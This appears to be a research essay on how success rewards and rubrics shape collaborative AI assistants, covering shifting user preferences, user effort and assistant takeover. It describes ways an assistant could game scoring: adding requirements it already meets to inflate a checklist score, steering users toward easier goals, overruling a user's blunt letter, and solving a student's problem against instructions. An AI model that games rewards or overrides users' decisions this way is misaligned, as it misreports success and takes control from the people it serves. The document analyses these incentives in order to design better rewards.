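Suppose a user asks for a one-page summary comparing three suppliers. The assistant writes a good draft, but while reading it the user realises that their manager only needs to compare prices and delivery dates. The user asks for a table instead, and is happy with the one the assistant makes.

A trainer wrote a ten-point rubric before the conversation. It gives 4 points for a page of prose, 3 for covering all three suppliers and 3 for correct figures. An updated rubric would give the 4 points for a table instead.

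| Finished work | Original rubric | Updated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| One-page summary | 10 | 6 |
| Table | 6 | 10 |

The original rubric penalises the assistant for doing what the user asked. The assistant would have scored higher by talking the user out of the table.

This conflict seldom comes up in training, because a simulated user whose goal is the reference summary never asks for a table. But that means the assistant gets no practice with people who change their minds. It also gets no reward for suggesting a table, since the simulated user would turn it down.

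### Preferences that people can't state yet

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, criticise the assumption that users can state all their preferences when asked. They had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each person got questions about ten features, such as price, neckline and material, and could ask for examples or a technical explanation instead of answering. None of the 25 could answer everything from the start, and each chose one of these options at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. Any written preference counted towards these figures, so some people may have typed an answer simply because the question came up again.

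Another problem with a simulated user who can answer everything is that the assistant's best strategy is to bombard them with questions, as Saracay and colleagues point out. In CoShop, their shopping benchmark, GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions. It used a fifth of its questions to confirm preferences that users had already stated clearly.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, train assistants with simulated users who start with vague wishes. Each user has a hidden tree of requirements, in which "includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet" and then to "includes a cat". The user can't ask for a cat until the assistant has suggested one, put one in a draft or offered enough related options. The reward for a reply is:

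R = (|I_{t+1}| − |I_t|) − length penalty

I_t is the set of requirements that the user has discovered by turn t, so each new discovery earns 1 point. The length penalty is at most 1.

The assistant that Wu and colleagues trained to ask questions did slightly worse with these users than the original model. Its discovery score was lower on all three tasks, including 37.3 against 38.2 in creative writing, because it mostly asked questions that the users couldn't answer yet. The best version of the same original model trained with DiscoverLLM scored 42.4 in creative writing.

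The evidence from people is weaker. In a study of 75 writers split into three groups of about 25, 84% of those who used a DiscoverLLM assistant rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% of those who used the untrained model, a difference of roughly one person.

DiscoverLLM still fixes the goal in advance, because the requirement trees come from finished stories, articles and drawings. The assistant can help users discover what is in the tree, but the users can't come to want anything else. They also never drop a requirement once they discover it. The study gives some support for this simplification, since only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal of a preference. But the participants were paid to do short writing tasks and may have had little reason to reconsider.

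### Who sets the requirements in real conversations?

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, which uses language models to break the goals of a conversation into requirements and trace each requirement to the messages that created or influenced it. People checked a sample of its output and found it over 90% accurate. The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning.

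Depending on the type of task, users did 75–89% of the goal-shaping, and models did 96–99% of the execution. But the models' share of the shaping rose as goals became more specific. Models rarely set the overall aim, such as a day's itinerary for Manhattan, but contributed more to detailed requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch. In data analysis, models eventually introduced more requirements than users did.

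Even the requirements that users introduced were often reactions to the assistant's work. Kim and colleagues examined 30 such requirements that the assistant had influenced. Of these, 60% followed a draft or other material from the assistant, as the request for a supplier table did. A list of requirements written before the conversation would miss them.

Users don't always notice how much the assistant has decided. Ten people planned a trip with a language model and then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation. Nine said it showed them something they had been unaware of. One participant agreed with the final result but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

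### Earning points for requirements already met

A trainer could include requirements that emerge during the work by building a checklist from the finished conversation. The CoTrace simulations suggest a problem with this. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro played both users and assistants, and the finished work met 75.1% of the requirements that the assistant created but 62.7% of those that the user created.

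The finished work met the assistant's requirements more often than the user's, mainly because the assistant carried out 35.3% of its own in the same turn that it introduced them. The finished work met 61.5% of the rest, nearly the same rate as for the user's requirements. The number of requirements created in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the output (−0.002).

An assistant can therefore raise its score on such a checklist by adding requirements that it already meets. If a conversation has n requirements and the work meets m of them, the score is m/n. After the assistant adds k requirements that the work already meets, the score becomes:

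(m + k) / (n + k)

An assistant can raise any score below 100% by adding goals that the work already meets. Suppose a user asks for five things and gets three, for a score of 60%. The assistant then says that the document should also have a title, numbered sections, a short introduction, page numbers and a consistent font, all of which it already has. The score rises to 80%, although the user is still missing two of the things they asked for.

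Kim and colleagues didn't train an assistant on such a checklist, so their results don't show that one would learn this trick. But their simulations suggest the trick would be easiest with users who give vague instructions. When simulated users were vaguer, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%, so these users would have less influence over their own checklists.

Counting only the user's requirements would close the loophole but also exclude the assistant's good ideas, such as noting which suppliers' prices include tax. A compromise is to count the assistant's suggestions if the user accepts them, though a busy user may accept suggestions without caring about them. DiscoverLLM avoids the problem because its fixed tree determines which requirements earn a reward.

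### Scoring preferences that change

*ACCORD* (2026) tests assistants with simulated users who reveal, relax or replace their preferences during the conversation. It has 100 shopping tasks with about five preferences each and 100 travel-booking tasks with about eleven each. If the result meets the user's basic goal, the outcome score is the average score across all the preferences. An LLM judge scores the shopping preferences, while a program checks the travel preferences exactly.

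The table shows the four kinds of preference and the scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested.

| Kind of preference | What the simulated user does | Scoring | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | Reveals it only when asked | Nothing if missed | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | Gives way if the assistant reports difficulty | Partial credit if missed | 0.93 | 0.93 |
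| Unachievable | Accepts a fallback after learning that the first choice is unavailable | Full credit for the fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | Reveals it only after the assistant mentions that option | Nothing if missed | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Claude satisfied every preference in only 25.7% of the shopping tasks and 21.0% of the travel tasks. Prompting it to consider its uncertainty before each step raised the shopping figure to 29.1% but lowered the travel figure to 19.0%. Scores for flexible preferences are high partly because missing one still earns some credit.

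In shopping, triggered preferences were by far the hardest kind, and the other four models scored between 0.09 and 0.19 on them. The simulated user caused some of this, because in tests it failed to reveal a triggered preference about a fifth of the time after the assistant had mentioned the right option. But that didn't happen often enough to explain such low scores on its own. In travel, Claude did slightly worse on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones.

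The benchmark's treatment of triggered preferences is also debatable. In one of its examples, a shopper has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes, but wants them once the assistant mentions a pair that has them. If the assistant never mentions the plates, the shopper never forms the wish, yet the outcome score still falls. This makes sense if the score represents what the shopper would want with better information. However, the benchmark fixes this preference in advance, and a real shopper might hear about the plates and not care. *ACCORD* therefore changes the point at which the user expresses a preference more than it lets the user form a new one.

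### Can the check follow the user?

Trainers can keep an exact check when the goal changes if they fix the user's final request in advance. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) took tasks that already had reliable checks and built conversations backwards from them, so that the user's last request is always the original task. Before that, the user reveals details gradually, revises them or switches from a related task. GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of a set of school maths problems when given them directly, but 80.5% after six such changes. The check is exact only for the final request, so it doesn't measure how well the assistant helped along the way.

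A similar benchmark shows that the changes themselves cause most of the difficulty. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users add, replace and withdraw requirements. When users made the most changes, the share of fully correct solutions fell by 34 to 45 percentage points across eight models. In one comparison, the average score was 0.78 when the user gave the final task directly, 0.73 in a long conversation without changes and 0.47 in an equally long one with changes.

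In both benchmarks, the user arrives at the same final goal whatever the assistant does. But in Drift-Bench++, from *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), a question from the assistant can prompt the simulated user to adopt a different goal, sometimes without fully saying so. The user can move only between goals that the researchers have already tested, so each possible final goal has its own check. On shopping tasks, an assistant that asked no questions succeeded 45.9% of the time after a change of goal, compared with 53.3% for the best method that asked questions.

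For the supplier comparison, a trainer could prepare one check for the summary and another for the table. But neither would work if the user decided on a chart. A language model would then have to infer the user's final goal from the conversation and grade the work against it, which is more flexible but adds another judgment that could be wrong.

An updated check also lets the assistant influence what it has to achieve. If it can't find one supplier's delivery dates, it could persuade the user that they don't matter, and the updated check would drop them. The original check would still require them, so a fixed goal protects the user from an assistant that steers them towards a goal that's easier to meet.

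### Leaving the verdict to the user

A trainer could ask the user whether the finished work is what they want, instead of inferring the final goal. CoShop includes a version of this, in which the assistant recommends five items and the simulated user picks one. The assistant succeeds if the user picks the target item, which a real customer bought or rated highly.

In the clothing tasks, GPT-5.2 included the target among its recommendations 65% of the time, but the user picked it only 56% of the time. Saracay and colleagues then gave the simulated users complete product descriptions and their full set of preferences. For every model, these informed users picked the target more often than the assistant had ranked it first. A user's judgment is therefore more useful when the user knows enough to compare the options, and that depends partly on what the assistant has told them. CoShop can detect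 a poor choice because it still has a fixed target. If the user's approval were the only reward, an assistant that explained too little could receive the full reward for the wrong item.

Relying on the user's verdict also makes the reward less objective. Like other ratings, the verdict can vary from person to person and rise with flattery, and the same user might change their mind about the supplier table after showing it to their manager. A simulated user's verdict is only a guess at what a real person would have come to want.

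A program could still check the prices and delivery dates, as it could check the flights in a travel plan. The user would then only have to judge whether the format suits its purpose and whether anything important is missing.

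## What effort does a success score leave out?

A success score depends only on the finished work, so two conversations that produce the same supplier table get the same reward, even if one user answered a single question and the other had to point out three wrong delivery dates, paste in the price list twice and read four drafts. If every conversation in a GRPO group ends with a correct table, training does not make the ones that took less of the user's effort more likely.

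### Seventy times the text for the same grade

Imai and colleagues measured how much such conversations differ. Most of their data come from Collaborative Gym, a shared workspace where a person and an assistant can both search, edit documents and run code. Users planned trips (112 sessions), analysed data tables (69), or wrote the related-work section of a research paper, which summarises earlier studies (47). The assistants ran on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The main analyses use the 184 sessions that produced a finished artifact. They also collected 42 sessions in which university students used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large set of ChatGPT conversations and chart the result.

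They calculated the cost of each session like this:

C = user tokens + 0.5 × assistant tokens

The assistant's tokens count half because people usually read faster than they write. Among travel plans in the top quality group, C ranged from 854 to 60,324, a 70.6-fold difference. That ratio isn't typical, because it compares the two extremes and the users were planning different trips. But in all four tasks, sessions with the same grade often differed in C by a factor of ten or more. The spread was similarly wide when the researchers grouped sessions by the users' own ratings.

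C may overstate how much people read, because the assistants in Collaborative Gym sometimes produced long outputs that a user could skim. C also depends mostly on the assistant's text.

To combine quality and cost, Imai and colleagues use an index:

P = z(Q) − z(C)

Q is the LLM judge's grade for the artifact, and z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task. Suppose travel plans have an average grade of 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and an average cost of 8,000 with a standard deviation of 4,000.

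| Session | Grade | User tokens | Assistant tokens | C | z(Q) | z(C) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, excellent plan | 5 | 500 | 3,000 | 2,000 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| Long, excellent plan | 5 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 14,000 | +1 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Short, average plan | 4 | 500 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

A success score gives the two excellent plans the same reward, while the index puts them three points apart. The index also ranks the short, average plan above the long, excellent one. That ranking might suit someone planning a weekend away but not someone planning a honeymoon. The index's equal weights are a choice, although Imai and colleagues report that their main findings hold with other weights.

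### When more conversation goes with better work

In some tasks, longer sessions went with better results, so effort is not simply waste. For each task, the table shows the rank correlation between effort and quality, and between the assistant's rate of probing (questions that clarify or redirect the work) and the index P.

| Task | Cost and quality | Assistant's probing and P |
|---|---|---|
| Related-work writing | +0.55 | +0.35 |
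| Travel planning | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| Data analysis | −0.13 | +0.03 |
| Visualisation | −0.48 | −0.05 |

Imai and colleagues suggest that extra conversation helps people write a fuller review of earlier studies, while in good visualisation sessions people settle quickly on a hypothesis and a chart. These findings are correlations, so they don't establish whether the conversation caused the difference. A student whose code keeps failing will send more messages and may still submit a worse chart, even if every message helped.

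The researchers then compared the quarter of sessions with the highest P to the quarter with the lowest. The assistant probed in 44% of its turns in the productive sessions and 27% in the unproductive ones. In the first 30% of each session, the figures were 48% and 31%. Session length explains some of this apparent evidence for asking early. The assistant averaged 1.81 probing questions per session in both groups, which is a larger share of a shorter conversation, and productive sessions are shorter partly because P penalises length.

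The finding about repair is harder to explain by length. Users corrected misunderstandings in 3.9% of their turns in productive sessions and 8.0% in unproductive ones, or 0.22 and 0.83 times per session. Users in productive sessions also agreed with or acknowledged the assistant about three times as often per turn. This fits the idea that a question at the start can save the user several corrections later, but confirming it would take an experiment that varies the assistant's questions.

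Asking users to rate the result wouldn't reliably make the score reflect their effort. When Imai and colleagues compared Collaborative Gym sessions of similar quality, those that took more effort got lower satisfaction ratings (a correlation of −0.24), but ratings of the outcome hardly changed (−0.04). In the visualisation task, students were more confident in their result after sessions that took more effort (+0.41). The work may have given them good reason for confidence, or people may value what they have worked hard on.

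### What a token count misses

A table of 40 prices might contain 300 tokens, which adds only 150 to C, but checking each price against the supplier's quotation could take an hour. If the assistant adds 600 tokens explaining where each price came from, C rises by another 300, even though the explanation may save most of that hour. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a taxonomy of risks in working with AI, calls the strain of constantly monitoring and checking AI output "verification fatigue".

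Imai and colleagues acknowledge that tokens don't directly measure attention, frustration or the work of judging whether an answer is correct. Asking people how long the work took may not help much either. They cite a 2025 study in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed they had been 20% faster.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to measure some of what a count leaves out. Their cost for a conversation is:

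A = Σ [1 + reading effort + avoidability]

The sum runs over the optional questions the assistant asks, and each of the two added terms lies between 0 and 1. An LLM judge rates how hard a question is to understand and answer, and whether it was worth asking. A question is worth asking if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the assistant can't find it in the conversation or look it up. For example, proposing a replacement that only the customer can approve scores well on this test, while asking customers to confirm their only order scores badly.

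Two annotators then compared 60 pairs of conversations that had the same number of questions and were similar in length. Leaving out ties, they found the conversation with the higher A more tiring 75% of the time. Whether the questions were worth asking predicted their judgments almost as well on its own (73.6%), while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance (56.7%). This shows that conversations with nearly equal token counts can feel quite different. Length may still matter, since the researchers chose pairs of similar length. The annotators only read the conversations, so they may have missed some of the frustration of taking part.

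### Does further effort still pay?

A single total for effort doesn't show whether the last hour of work was as useful as the first. In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed plotting the value of the joint work against the user's effort, a framework they call collaborative effort scaling. The curve rises as long as the user's effort is improving the work and is flat when more effort adds nothing. A success score records only the curve's final height. The paper appeared at a 2026 conference as *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*.

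The paper's five case studies show how effort can go wrong even when the assistant does what the user asked:

- A data scientist gets a complete report with hundreds of lines of code. It is so hard to digest that wrong assumptions go unnoticed, and the data scientist struggles to think of useful follow-up questions.
- A tourist gets an itinerary for Rome without any reasons for the choices. The tourist asks question after question, gets poor answers and ends up researching the trip by hand.
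- A client with a new home and a first child realises that their original account of their goals and tolerance for risk was wrong. The adviser responds to the correction with contradictory recommendations.
- A student finishes the homework with the assistant's answers but learns little.
- A mathematician gets one useful idea from many flawed proofs, and later concludes that working alone would have been faster.

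Cutting effort would have helped the tourist and the mathematician. The data scientist and the student needed to put in more effort and to have an assistant that made it worthwhile. These cases are illustrations, so they don't show how common each problem is.

Shen and colleagues also ran a simulation in Collaborative Gym, with GPT-4o playing users who wanted travel plans. They measured effort by the number of rounds, up to 30, and used a language model to check whether each plan made sense and met the user's constraints. Scores rose for about five rounds, then levelled off. The table compares each model working alone with the same model working with the simulated user.

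| Model | Alone | First draft with user | Final plan with user | Best plan along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.680 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.441 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.507 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.496 | 0.534 |

Only Claude 4.0 Sonnet clearly benefited from working with the user. GPT-4o did worse with the user than alone, and its final plans were no better than its first drafts. Shen and colleagues found that the collaborative versions were more likely to get stuck repeating actions.

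Shen and colleagues measure whether later rounds improve a plan by its "refinement gain", the best score in the conversation minus the score of the first draft. This can't be negative, so it misses rounds that make a plan worse. They tested each model in two versions, and in five of the eight cases the final plan scored slightly lower than the first draft.

Shen and colleagues compared two versions of an AI assistant, one with a separate step for deciding whether to message the user, work on the task or wait, and one without it. With Claude 4.0 Sonnet, the final plans scored almost the same, at 0.665 with the step and 0.672 without it. The researchers also estimated how much the score would fall if the user left after too many rounds without good progress. This loss was 0.232 with the step and 0.138 without it, so the success score leaves out how much more patience users need with the version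 that has the step.

The study covers one task with simulated users and models that are now old. The number of rounds is also a cruder measure of effort than a token count, because a round spent approving a hotel counts as much as one spent rewriting the whole itinerary.

### Doesn't a turn limit already discourage waste?

Trainers usually limit the length of a conversation, so one might expect a success reward to discourage wasted effort without any extra terms. An assistant that wastes rounds has fewer left for the task and should fail more often. With L rounds and a limit of T, the reward is:

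R = S if L ≤ T, and 0 otherwise

The round limit penalises waste only in conversations that would otherwise come close to it. In the word-count example, two questions and a submission take three rounds. ColBench allows ten, so the assistant could add seven pointless rounds and still earn a reward of 1. Suppose it always asks two needless questions, and one task in 20 needs nine or ten rounds without them. It would fail that task but earn the same reward on the other 19, so its average reward would fall by at most 0.05. A limit of three would leave no room for extra questions in the word-count task, but it would make the long task impossible.

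In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems with limits of up to ten turns. After each wrong answer, the model was told only to try again. With a plain success reward, a correct answer on the fifth turn earns as much as one on the first, which could encourage blind guessing. The team therefore multiplied the reward by γ^t, where t is the turn and γ is less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.9 on the first turn and 0.59 on the fifth.

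In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested what an assistant learns about user effort when it is rewarded only for success. The assistant gets a vague description of a software problem and has to find the functions that need changing. It can question a simulated user who has the full description. A question counts as low-effort if the answer is in that description, and as higher-effort if the user has to investigate or can't answer. A session also counts as high-effort if the assistant gives a wrong answer without asking anything.

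| Reward during training | Task score | Sessions that were low-effort throughout |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Success only | 56.8 | 42.5% |
| Success + effort | 55.5 | 87.2% |
| Success + effort + user's preferences | 56.3 | 75.6% |

Training on success alone raised the task score by 18 points but did not reduce effort, even with the length limit. Adding the effort term doubled the share of low-effort sessions with almost no loss in task score. In a separate comparison, an assistant trained without a bonus or penalty for its questions asked 4.65 per session, and only about half were good. An assistant trained with both asked 1.10 per session, and 93% were good.

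These figures depend on how a simulated user judges effort. When 33 people with programming experience tried the assistant trained with all three rewards, they found that it asked more high-effort and more low-effort questions than the untrained model or GPT-5. They still said the number of questions was about right in 79% of sessions.

A success reward can also lead a model to ask too few questions. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, trained a model to find objects in videos from vague requests, such as "the red car" when there are several. When only the final result was rewarded, the model often stopped asking before it had identified which object the user meant, or repeated questions that yielded no new information.

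A tighter limit on questions works better. Zhang and colleagues limited eight existing models to one, two or three optional questions in customer service and shopping tasks. These limits cut the attention cost A by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively, and the models kept 86–94% of their task reward. But the models could earn much of that reward without asking anything. They kept only 49%, 71% and 80% of the additional reward that came from asking.

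The cap also counts messages, and one message can contain several questions. It can't make a model choose better questions, and the models differed greatly in how much their questions helped. On telecom tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

To distinguish between conversations below the limit, a trainer has to penalize length, as Wu and colleagues do with their token penalty. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) describes a simple version that subtracts λ from the final score for every turn. With λ = 0.05, a successful conversation of three turns earns 0.85 and one of nine turns earns 0.55. Such penalties can change which models look best. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), Llama 4 Scout and K2Think V2 succeeded reasonably often but scored much lower once costs and penalties were included,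 while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored well at low cost.

The right penalty for each turn depends on the user. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their question limits suit people who would give up more than about two points of task reward, out of 100, to save one unit of attention. People who mind questions less are better off without a limit. A flat penalty also penalizes confirming a customer's only order as much as proposing a replacement that needs approval. And it treats a turn as a pure loss if the turn helps the user understand the work but doesn't improve it.

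## When does a success reward favour taking over?

The surest way for an assistant to save the user effort is to do the whole job itself, and many users want that. It becomes a takeover when the assistant does work or makes decisions that the user wanted or needed to handle.

### Work, decisions and delegation

Suppose a student has written most of a function for a programming course and asks why its loop skips the last word. If the assistant sends back a finished function, it has taken over the coding. The student had already decided what the function should do and wanted to write it themselves.

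Other users are glad to leave the work to the assistant but not the decisions. Suppose someone asks for a table comparing three suppliers, and the assistant leaves one out because its prices look too high. The user wanted help building the table, but the choice of suppliers to consider was theirs. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the milder example of someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay and probably doesn't want major changes to its content.

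Suppose an office manager asks the assistant to turn 40 invoices into a spreadsheet, and adds that the details don't matter. The assistant does all the work and makes dozens of small decisions, such as how to write the dates. This is delegation, because the manager knowingly handed over both the work and the decisions.

### Four premises

Reinforcement learning often encourages assistants to complete tasks on their own when they should leave important decisions to the user, as Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. For a success reward, the argument runs like this:

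1. The score depends only on the artifact.
2. The assistant is often better than the user at making the artifact.
3. The user's participation adds delay and mistakes.
4. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

If all four premises hold, training favours an assistant that works alone.

The first is true by definition when the reward depends only on success. The fourth describes what training does, but only if the policy sometimes works alone and sometimes with the user, because training can only compare behaviours the policy tries.

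Whether the second premise holds depends on the task. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR reports that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. These tasks have checkable answers, and most are in software. The models do worse on tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. So assistants are probably furthest ahead of users on tasks that a computer can check, which are also the tasks where trainers can most easily use a success reward.

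But an assistant that is better than the user at making the work can still succeed more often with the user involved. Suppose the assistant succeeds 95% of the time by itself. A user who could never have written the code reads it, catches half of the failures, and spoils 1% of the working versions by insisting on a wrong change. Together they succeed about 97% of the time (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5), even though the third premise is true of this user, who does add mistakes.

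What matters is therefore the difference that participation makes:

Δ = P(success with the user's participation) − P(success without it)

A success reward favours participation when Δ is positive and takeover when it is negative. When Δ is zero, the reward favours neither.

### The assistant as interviewer

Δ is positive when the user has information that the assistant needs, as in the word-count example, where asking about both choices beats guessing.

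People who program with AI seem to work best with a similar division of labour. In *CentaurEval* (2025), a benchmark for human-AI teams, successful teams usually split the medium and difficult tasks into phases. The person resolved the ambiguities and set the direction, then the AI refined the approach and sped up the programming. Some teams failed because the person accepted the AI's mistaken reading of the task. In others, the person had the right idea but handed over too much too early, in one case letting the AI pursue a wrong approach for over 40 minutes before looking at the result. A success reward gives an assistant good reason to avoid both failures by finding out early what the person knows.

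Once the assistant has both answers about the word-count function, a success reward gives it no reason to involve the user further. It can write the code alone and pass every time. If the user writes the code instead and makes an uncaught mistake one time in ten, the expected score falls from 1 to 0.9. The policy with the highest expected score is therefore to interview the user and then write all the code alone.

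ColBench makes this outcome even more likely because its simulated user answers questions but never writes code, so an assistant trained there gets no practice at sharing the programming. Shen and colleagues criticise agents that treat users mainly as a source of clarification, since people doing open-ended work also need to build their own understanding and inspect the agent's reasoning. Their criticism applies to an assistant that interviews the user well and then delivers 500 lines of code, even if the code is correct.

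For the office manager with the invoices, though, it is ideal for the assistant to interview the user and then build the work itself. The same policy can therefore serve one user very well and take over from another.

### When the user's help lowers the score

Teaching is the clearest case of a negative Δ, because a student's answer is usually less reliable than the assistant's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives an example in which a developer has told the model to guide a ninth-grade maths student without giving the answer. The student orders the model to ignore its instructions and solve a word problem. OpenAI wants the model to ask the student how to turn the description into an equation, and treats solving the problem as a violation.

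A check that only looks for "5 by 8 metres" would favour the violation, which is handing over the solution instead of giving hints. If the student reaches the answer 80% of the time with hints and the model reaches it 99% of the time alone, handing over the solution earns 0.19 more reward on average.

A limit on rounds can have the same effect even if the student makes no mistakes. A beginner who wants to write the word-count function one line at a time might need 12 rounds. If the limit is 10, the assistant gets no reward for that conversation, however good the code would have been.

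The assistant can also gain by overruling the user's decisions. Suppose a user wants a blunt letter of complaint, but the judge gives higher grades to polite ones. The assistant gets a higher reward if it softens the letter or talks the user into a softer one.

How often Δ is negative depends on the assistant as well as the user. In Shen and colleagues' travel-planning simulation, working with the user lowered GPT-4o's scores but raised Claude 4.0 Sonnet's, so training on those scores would have favoured taking over for GPT-4o and collaborating for Claude.

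### When participation makes no difference

If the assistant succeeds 95% of the time whether or not the user writes part of the code, a success reward doesn't consistently favour either way of working. One will score higher by chance in some GRPO groups and the other in others, but these differences average out over thousands of groups. The assistant will probably keep working as it did before training. This fits Sun and colleagues' experiment, in which training on success alone hardly changed the share of low-effort sessions.

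So it matters what assistants do when nothing depends on who acts. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a maze. A model and a person each control a figure, and the team wins when either figure reaches the target. On each turn the model can move its own figure or give the person the move, with or without a recommended direction. The model has the whole map, while the person sees only the area around their own figure. The researchers varied who started closer to the target. The table shows how often each model kept the first move for itself.

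| Model | Model closer | Equally close | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 100% | 17.5% |
| Command A+ | 95% | 97.5% | 22.5% |
| Command R | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |

The first three models solved such mazes almost perfectly on their own. They nearly always kept the first move when both figures started in the same place, although the person's move would have been just as good. But they usually involved the person when the person had the shorter route. Li and colleagues point out that a low rate of human involvement isn't proof of a takeover, because it may be a sensible division of labour. Command R, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, involved people more often but not more selectively.

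When the models did give the person the first move, they always recommended a direction, so they still influenced where the person moved the figure. That makes sense when only the model has the full map, but a similar habit would be less welcome if the decision were the user's to make.

Li and colleagues told these models to use as few turns as possible, but didn't train them on the result. A reward for success alone would have given them less reason to involve anyone. When the person was closer, the person needed five moves and the model seven. Both routes were within the limit of ten, so both would earn a reward of 1, and GPT 5.6 Sol finished every maze. The study covers only one kind of task, with four of its own researchers playing the humans, so the preference for acting alone may not hold elsewhere.

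### How a time penalty can encourage takeover

Participation often lowers success slightly but teaches the user a lot. Suppose an assistant and a user can produce a small program in two ways. Comprehension is the share of later tasks, such as explaining, debugging and changing the program, that the user can do without the assistant. The numbers are invented.

| Way of working | Success | Comprehension | User's time |
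|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant works alone | 0.95 | 0.3 | 5 minutes |
| Assistant and user work together | 0.90 | 0.7 | 20 minutes |

A reward that includes all three could be:

R = success + w × comprehension − c × minutes

Here w is the weight on comprehension and c is the penalty per minute. If both are zero, only success counts, and working alone scores 0.05 higher. Working together raises comprehension by 0.4, so without a time penalty it scores higher when 0.4w > 0.05, or w > 0.125. Full comprehension must therefore be worth more than an eighth as much as a working program.

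If each minute costs 0.01, the 15 extra minutes cost 0.15. Now 0.4w must exceed 0.20, so w must exceed 0.5. For any cost per minute, working together wins when:

w > 0.125 + 37.5c

A penalty on the user's time can therefore strengthen the incentive to take over. If the trainer adds the penalty but leaves out comprehension, the lead for working alone grows from 0.05 to 0.20.

With GRPO, the time penalty can have an even larger effect. In a group of eight conversations, four solo and four joint, there is a 53% chance that all eight pass. If only success counts, the assistant then learns nothing from the group. With the penalty, the solo conversations earn 0.95 each and the joint ones 0.80. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, these rewards become advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for passing and failing in the first word-count group. So in more than half of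 such groups, the penalty strongly favours working alone, where a reward for success alone would have no effect.

Trainers still have good reason to penalise effort, since a penalty can remove needless questions and repairs. Imai and colleagues conclude that effort should go where it contributes meaningfully to the outcome, rather than simply being minimised. But they measure the outcome by the quality of the artifact, so 15 minutes that only improve the user's understanding would still count as effort with no benefit.

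The right weight on comprehension also depends on the user. An experienced programmer might understand the program equally well either way, and then no value of w would justify the extra 15 minutes. Someone who needs the program once and will then delete it has little need to understand it.

### What if users want the assistant to do everything?

A serious objection to treating solo work as a problem is that many people will want an assistant to finish a day's programming by itself if it can, just as they would with a human contractor. Making them take part would waste their time and might make the result worse. Askell and colleagues also say that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it.

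Evidence from real conversations partly supports the objection. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 249,834 conversations from Claude's consumer chat service. In 41% of conversations, users asked for the entire output at once. The AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 58.7% of conversations about slide decks and 53.3% of those about converting documents to another format.

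But across all tasks, that share was only 18.2%. In 72% of conversations, the person led and the AI assisted. Users substantially reworked the output in 46% to 60% of conversations, depending on the stakes, and used it unchanged in 13% to 21%. So people who ask for everything at once don't necessarily want to give up control. Even within one type of task, such as making slides, some users directed the work closely while others left nearly all of it to the AI.

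These figures probably understate delegation, because they exclude Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for longer independent work. They also measure how much the user did rather than how much the user wanted to do, so the manager's invoices and the student's homework would look the same if the AI did everything.

Askell and colleagues address this distinction in the published rules for Claude. They consider reliance acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection", but the situation changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. They also want Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own purview. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug, it can say so, but should then try to fix it the user's way. If it notices other bugs while doing this, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

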